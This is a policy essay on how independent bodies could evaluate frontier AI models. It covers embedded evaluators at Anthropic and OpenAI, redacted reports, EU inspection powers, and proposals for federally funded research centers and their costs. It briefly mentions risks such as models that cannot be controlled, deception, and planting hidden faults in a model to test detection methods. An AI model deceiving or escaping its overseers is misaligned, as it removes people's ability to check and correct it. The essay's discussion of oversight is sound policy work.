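In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR staff "employee-like access." Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero,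 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

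Liam Byrne, the chairman of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. On December 4 Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee had to take on trust much of the evidence for an important finding, that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

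OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named as assessors Apollo, METR, and two other AI research organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. Several researchers told reporters that the program fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

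The published terms support the critics. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether they get any access beyond what was first agreed. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). However, it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

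OpenAI in effect has some of the powers over its assessors that a federal agency has over an FFRDC it sponsors. It helps decide what they study, what they see and how long they stay. But an FFRDC is usually assessing a product made by someone other than its sponsor.

Apollo and Transluce, though, have protections for publishing their findings that the federal rules don't guarantee to an FFRDC. Both can tell the public when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A sponsoring agreement for an AI center could copy both terms, and they would have been useful when officials told CAISI to pause its reports.

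Evaluators' financial independence is another weak point. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot. Goodfire has closer ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like contract work.

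Anthropic has also looked beyond nonprofits for evaluators, partnering with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company's $1 billion is 20 times what CAISI would receive in five years at its current budget. But Accenture profits when customers adopt AI, so it has a stake in the results, which is the kind of conflict that the FFRDC rules are meant to prevent.

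A federally funded center could send its own staff into these companies. They would have security clearances and follow stricter rules on outside interests. But the center would have to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, so a developer might tell the center less than it tells METR, for fear that the government would use the information to restrict a product. The sponsoring agreement would have to specify in advance which findings go to which officials and what those officials may do with them.

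### Access by law

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without an invitation, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The risk of losing European customers gives companies a reason to cooperate even if they sell nothing to any government, so it could help AI testers in the way the Air Force's purchases helped MITRE.

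The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption covers companies' testing of their own models. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on the market but might have little power over dangerous behavior during development, which is Apollo's main concern.

In the United States, companies still give the government access to frontier AI models voluntarily, and creating an FFRDC would not change that. A center could supply experts to carry out inspections, but Congress would have to create the right to inspect.

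### Could the government build its own model?

The government could avoid asking for access by building a frontier model itself. It would then know exactly how the model was trained, and its researchers would gain the kind of experience that made the Radiation Laboratory's staff good judges of radar. The national laboratories already have some of the resources they would need, including decades of scientific data and supercomputers that can generate more through simulations. CSIS reports that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models."

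That money is for scientific research, and the plan depends on the same companies that a safety center would need to judge. The greater difficulty is that a government model that matched the best one when it was finished could be well behind within a year, so Congress would have to pay to replace it repeatedly. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released three successive versions of Claude Fable in about six months. A government model would also add one more organization to the race to build stronger systems.

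A smaller model would be more practical. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the training data and the code. An American center could do the same and use the model to check its own methods. For example, one team could secretly train a fault into the model and another could try to find it. Outsiders would need a company's help to run that experiment on the company's model from the start of training.

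## Proposals to give AI safety work to a federally funded center

People who want the US government to do more AI safety work disagree about whether to create a new center, give the work to existing ones, or enlarge CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists has published plans for all three. One of two older proposals, both from 2023, would have gone much further than any of those plans.

### Two proposals from 2023

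In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, May 2023), Samuel Hammond called for a government project modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb. The leading AI companies would have to work together on safety research and disclose their plans to officials in confidence, but they could continue their ordinary commercial work. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, they would have to accept safety tests and outside audits and keep the trained parameters private. They could train the riskiest models only in secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks.

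Hammond also wanted the government to train models more powerful than any company could profitably build, so that researchers could find the dangers years in advance. He compared the Manhattan Project's cost, $24 billion in today's money, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, and thought several billion dollars would be enough. In 2023 that would have paid to train GPT-4 more than ten times, but it looks smaller compared with what Anthropic and Accenture now plan to spend on evaluation alone.

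Hammond would compel companies to take part from the start, which addresses the access problem that voluntary testing doesn't solve. Congress would probably have to pass new laws first. The plan is also risky, because a government project that trains the most powerful models could create one that nobody can control. Hammond accepts this risk, but would prefer to discover such a model under controlled conditions.

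That October, NAIAC, a committee that advises the president, made a more modest proposal. Its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) recommended a rapid response team that would keep a current list of AI-specific dangers, test models, and help companies and agencies deal with incidents. The committee wanted to put the team in an existing FFRDC. The Commerce Department would be the lead sponsor and the Defense or Energy Department a co-sponsor, so the team could work on commercial, civilian government and classified systems.

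The committee had a good precedent in the Computer Emergency Response Team, which DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, set up inside the Software Engineering Institute in the 1980s. The team had basic capabilities within several months. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency now supports the team's work, although the Defense Department still sponsors the institute. An FFRDC can therefore take on an urgent new job quickly and later gain support for it from a second agency.

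### A larger CAISSI

The Federation of American Scientists' mid-2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

The memo's plan includes a highly secure computing facility with no outside connections. Some tests require a complete copy of a model, which the facility would have to protect because a foreign government might try to steal it. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models, but the security would take a long time to build.

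The law would make the center's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks and let the director warn the National Security Council directly, a right the scientists of the 1952 Summer Study lacked. However, this access would not protect the center from the president. Under the memo's proposal, the center would report to Congress every year on its performance. It would be better protected if it also had the right to send Congress its warnings.

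An enlarged CAISSI could avoid the procedure for founding an FFRDC and start hiring as soon as it had the money. It would still have to pay its staff as government employees. The memo suggests bonuses and special hiring rules, which would narrow but not close the gap with industry.

The memo's target was full capacity by early 2027, but in November 2026 CAISSI still had $10 million a year. According to the memo, members of both parties in Congress had introduced bills to write the center into law. A center established by law would be harder for an administration to rename or redirect. Another bipartisan bill on AI standards and evaluation, S. 3952, has been before Congress since February 26, 2026.

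### A National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a National AI Laboratory, a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations involved Commerce, which, according to the proposal, lacks the experts to carry them out. The laboratory would develop ways to measure and compare models, support international standards, look for security flaws, and advise the government on which AI models and hardware to stop companies from exporting.

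The proposal describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 people and $130 million a year. Either version would work closely with CAISSI, exchange staff with it, and answer to it for the quality of its work.

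The laboratory would also help Commerce promote American AI abroad. If it found that a leading American model was unsafe, publishing the finding could hurt the exports that Commerce, its sponsor, was trying to increase. The federal ban on conflicts of interest covers the laboratory but not its sponsor, so Commerce would have to address this conflict in the sponsoring agreement. The agreement could, for example, put trade advice and safety testing under different managers and guarantee the testers' right to publish.

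### Existing centers as outside assessors

On October 9, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu that the Defense Department use four of its existing FFRDCs to test AI models under Executive Order 14409. The four are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. All four have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity.

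The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns the work to one of the centers, and the developer gives that center access.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated computing environment and keeps full records.
4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report on whether the model exceeds each threshold, does not exceed it, or falls into an undetermined category.
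5. The director of the NSA decides whether to designate it a covered frontier model.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Liu roughly estimates that the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million and later years $20 million to $50 million. The centers would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year and use 38 to 58 staff years, less than 1% of the department's staff-year ceiling for fiscal 2021. The ceiling would therefore not prevent this plan, though the department might have to take the staff time from other projects.

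Between 20 and 30 of those staff years would go to the evaluations, or roughly one for each model. Under the executive order the government has a model for up to 30 days, so a center would need about a dozen people working full time on each evaluation, and it would have to start immediately. If the sponsor had to approve a new task order for every model, as the plan describes, the paperwork could use up much of the month. A standing order covering a year of tests would avoid the delay.

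Liu chose defense centers over CAISSI partly because CAISSI has too few people to test models that fast. Liu also thinks the security agencies are unlikely to share this work with an outside organization.

### Would a new laboratory meet the legal conditions?

To found the National AI Laboratory, Commerce would need funding and would also have to meet the conditions in the federal purchasing rules before it signed a contract. Four of those conditions matter most here.

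A new center must meet a need that existing organizations cannot meet effectively. According to the proposal, the Software Engineering Institute has deep expertise in AI but works on defense problems, the Commerce Department's own FFRDC concentrates on cybersecurity, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up other sciences. Companies study their own models, but the government needs experts who work in the public interest.

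Liu's plan weakens this argument because Commerce would find it harder to claim that nobody can test frontier models if four existing centers can. NIST can also buy AI research from an existing organization. In December 2025, it started two AI research centers with MITRE with $20 million in initial funding, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. One of them applies AI to manufacturing, so it does not fill the gap, but another agreement of the same kind might.

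Commerce could still make a convincing case if it defined the need narrowly. The defense centers would run secret tests of hacking ability for the security agencies, but none has the job of developing public methods for measuring whether a model is reliable, deceptive or easy to misuse. Private evaluators such as METR do some of this work, but only with the access that developers grant them. A vague mission such as "AI safety" would invite companies and existing centers to object during the comment period that they already do this work.

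The government must have people who can "adequately and objectively evaluate" the federally funded center's work. The proposal gives this job to CAISSI, but was written before CAISSI lost two directors and stopped publishing.

On paper, CAISI might still give the government enough expertise to meet the condition. Its staff have plenty of experience testing models. The *FAR Overhaul* text does not specify how many experts the government needs or where they must work, so Commerce could also count specialists at the NSA and elsewhere in NIST. The sponsor decides for itself whether it meets the condition.

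The condition looks doubtful. A center with $10 million a year would be checking the work of a laboratory that has 13 times its budget and offers better pay to the same few specialists. The Bell Report warned of this problem in 1962. CAISSI's reviews may also not be objective if the White House influences its findings. Commerce should therefore rebuild CAISSI before founding a laboratory that depends on CAISSI's judgment. The proposal recommends expanding both, but it treats CAISSI's expansion as a complement to the laboratory when it may be a requirement.

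The sponsor must provide reasonably continuous funding, which, according to the proposal, may depend on the congressional committees that approve spending each year. Commerce has not managed to get CAISSI more than $10 million, so a promise of $130 million a year for five years would not be very credible. The prototype would be easier to sustain because Commerce already supports one FFRDC of about that size. A second sponsor, such as the Energy Department, would make the funding less dependent on Commerce's budget.

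The proposal says that many universities and nonprofits, including nonprofits devoted to AI measurement, have expertise relevant to operating the center. Fewer are probably free of conflicts of interest. A university may receive research money from an AI company, and its professors may own shares in one. METR relies on free use of developers' models. MITRE has the most experience and sells no AI models, but the government already depends on it heavily.

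The rules require only that the center itself be free of conflicts and separate from the rest of its parent organization. A university could therefore run the laboratory while another of its departments worked with an AI company. Commerce could set stricter terms, such as requiring the laboratory's leaders and evaluators to sell their shares in AI developers, but this would drive away some good candidates.

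### How long it would take

Under the proposal, the laboratory would open within two years. That schedule allows for at least three public notices over 90 days, as the old rules required. The rules now require only one notice, but this barely affects the schedule because most of the time goes into planning and choosing an operator.

Recent FFRDCs took 12 to 18 months to go from notice to full operation, by the proposal's estimate. Commerce announced its cybersecurity center on April 22, 2013, and awarded MITRE the contract 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. The Department of Homeland Security announced its systems engineering center in April 2008 and selected MITRE to run it in 2009. MITRE already ran other FFRDCs, so a new nonprofit might need longer.

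If Commerce published a notice in January 2027 and took 17 months, it would award the contract in June 2028. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release around six more versions of Claude Fable by then. A plan to test a particular model, or even a particular danger, could be out of date before the laboratory had any staff.

The delay would do less harm to long-term research, such as finding ways to detect deception, because the methods should carry over to later models. It is a serious drawback for emergency advice. The advisory committee's proposal to use an existing center suits that work better, and the team could move to a new laboratory later. Congress could also shorten the wait a little by ordering Commerce to create the laboratory, since a center required by law needs no advance notice. Congress bars the Defense Department from founding new FFRDCs.

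### How many people the money would buy

The Software Engineering Institute's $130 million for 700 people comes to about $186,000 per person. The pay cap for most federal workers is a little under $200,000 a year. Industry pay in the National AI Laboratory proposal is twice that cap for new PhDs, or about $400,000, and five times the cap for senior researchers, or about $1 million. The table shows how many people three annual budgets would cover at each rate.

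| Annual budget | Institute's average cost ($186,000) | New PhD in industry (about $400,000) | Senior researcher in industry (about $1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$10 million** (CAISSI) | 54 | 25 | 10 |
| **$24 million** (Commerce's cybersecurity FFRDC, FY2024) | 129 | 60 | 24 |
| **$130 million** (Software Engineering Institute) | 700 | 325 | 130 |

The columns are not quite comparable because the institute's average covers all of its spending, including buildings, equipment and support staff, while the industry figures cover only pay. A center that matched industry pay would therefore have fewer people than the last two columns show, and it would also need computing.

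A real center would mix these rates. With $24 million, it could spend $3 million on computing, hire six senior researchers at $1 million each, and use the remaining $15 million to hire about 80 more people at the institute's average cost. That is enough for the prototype laboratory, and six strong researchers could lead several projects. CAISSI's whole budget would cover three senior researchers, $1 million of computing and about 32 other people, if the law let it pay such salaries.

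The gap between the highest and lowest salaries could cause resentment, as pay differences did at the Radiation Laboratory. But the center might not have to match industry pay. According to the proposal, many top researchers in industry have looked for university jobs at much lower salaries because they want to choose their own problems and publish the results. If five of the six senior researchers accepted $500,000 instead of $1 million, the center could hire about 13 more people.

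An FFRDC can promise the freedom to publish only if its sponsor agrees. Researchers considering a pay cut in order to publish would also notice that Commerce's existing AI center had stopped publishing. Guaranteeing that freedom in the sponsoring agreement would cost the government almost nothing and might be worth more to recruits than a large raise.

### Independent of developers, dependent on the sponsor

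Liu's main argument for using FFRDCs is that sponsoring agencies, not AI developers, fund them, so a developer can't punish a center for an unfavorable report by cutting its income. Liu therefore concludes that the centers have no stake in whether a model counts as a covered frontier model.

The first half of this argument is mostly right, and it gives FFRDCs an advantage over private evaluators that developers pay. But federal rules let an FFRDC accept work from organizations outside the government if its sponsoring agreement allows it, so the protection isn't automatic. The general ban on conflicts of interest would probably rule out a contract with a developer whose model the center was testing, but an explicit ban on money from AI developers would be safer.

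The conclusion that the centers have no stake is weaker, because they depend on their sponsor. Liu wants outside assessors to check the NSA's judgment, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and every official who would assign the work, pay for it and receive the report works for that department too. A center that found the NSA had misjudged a model would have to criticize part of its own sponsor in a report to that sponsor.

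Liu concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the current arrangement. They do seem to be an improvement for catching ordinary technical mistakes. If an NSA team set up a test badly and a model scored too low, a second group of engineers would have a good chance of noticing, and nobody at the Pentagon would have much reason to hide the error.

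The plan would bring less improvement if the agencies' standards were wrong. The centers would test models against those standards, but nobody would ask them whether the standards measured the right danger. The NSA's director could also reject a center's conclusion in secret. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud computing services, in which independent assessors examine a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The comparison supports separating the test from the decision, but it does not show that an assessor could challenge the agency that wrote the test.

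A few changes would strengthen the check. The director could be required to give written reasons for overruling a center, and the congressional intelligence committees could receive both the report and the reasons. The government could also send some models to a center with a different sponsor, such as an Energy Department laboratory, and compare the results.

Liu describes auditors' criticisms of FFRDCs as problems of cost and management that do not significantly reduce the centers' technical ability. This is fair, but the main doubt is whether a defense center would contradict the NSA. The audits do not resolve that doubt because they did not test candor.

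### Which kind of organization suits which job

No single organization is the best place for all of this work. A university-affiliated research center (UARC), such as the Applied Physics Laboratory, can handle classified information and involve a university's researchers. But the Defense Department sponsors all existing UARCs, so they are better suited to military tests than to civilian standards.

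A university laboratory is better for open research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The National Science Foundation and DARPA have started a program called AI Forge, in which university-led teams will propose research on 15 problems in AI for national security, including how to make models easier to interpret. AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems. Long-term "block funding" like that of the Research Laboratory of Electronics in 1946 would give researchers the freedom to pursue questions the companies and agencies hadn't thought of.

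Private evaluators can move fastest, because several already work inside AI companies. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people question both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI has tested many models, but the objection is reasonable. The federation wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would then depend less on the companies, but would still need permission to see unreleased models.

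The table rates each kind of organization for four jobs. The ratings assume that developers cooperate, because none of these organizations has a legal right to inspect the developers' models.

| | Classified tests | Open alignment research | Standards | Rapid response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FFRDC** | Good. It can have cleared staff, secure facilities and access to trade secrets. | Fair. It can recruit well if its agreement guarantees publication. | Good at developing methods, but an agency has to adopt them. | Good at an existing center with a standing order. A new center would take too long to set up. |
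| **UARC** | Good, mainly for the Defense Department. | Fair. Professors and students can join the unclassified projects. | Fair. Civilian users may see its methods as military. | Fair. Defense customers would probably come first. |
| **University laboratory with block funding** | Poor. Secrecy conflicts with teaching and publication. | Best. Researchers can choose long-term problems and publish freely. | Fair. It can invent and check methods but can't make anyone use them. | Poor. Its staff have classes to teach and research of their own. |
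| **Agency office** | Good at the NSA for hacking. CAISSI has access to classified facilities but few staff. | Poor. Pay is low and priorities can change with each administration. | Best. NIST already does this for other technologies. | Fair. It has the authority to coordinate agencies but needs more experts. |
| **Private evaluator** | Poor, unless its staff have security clearances. | Good, though developers may redact some of the evidence. | Fair. It has practical experience, but its ties to developers may cause distrust. | Good inside companies where it already has staff, and poor elsewhere. |
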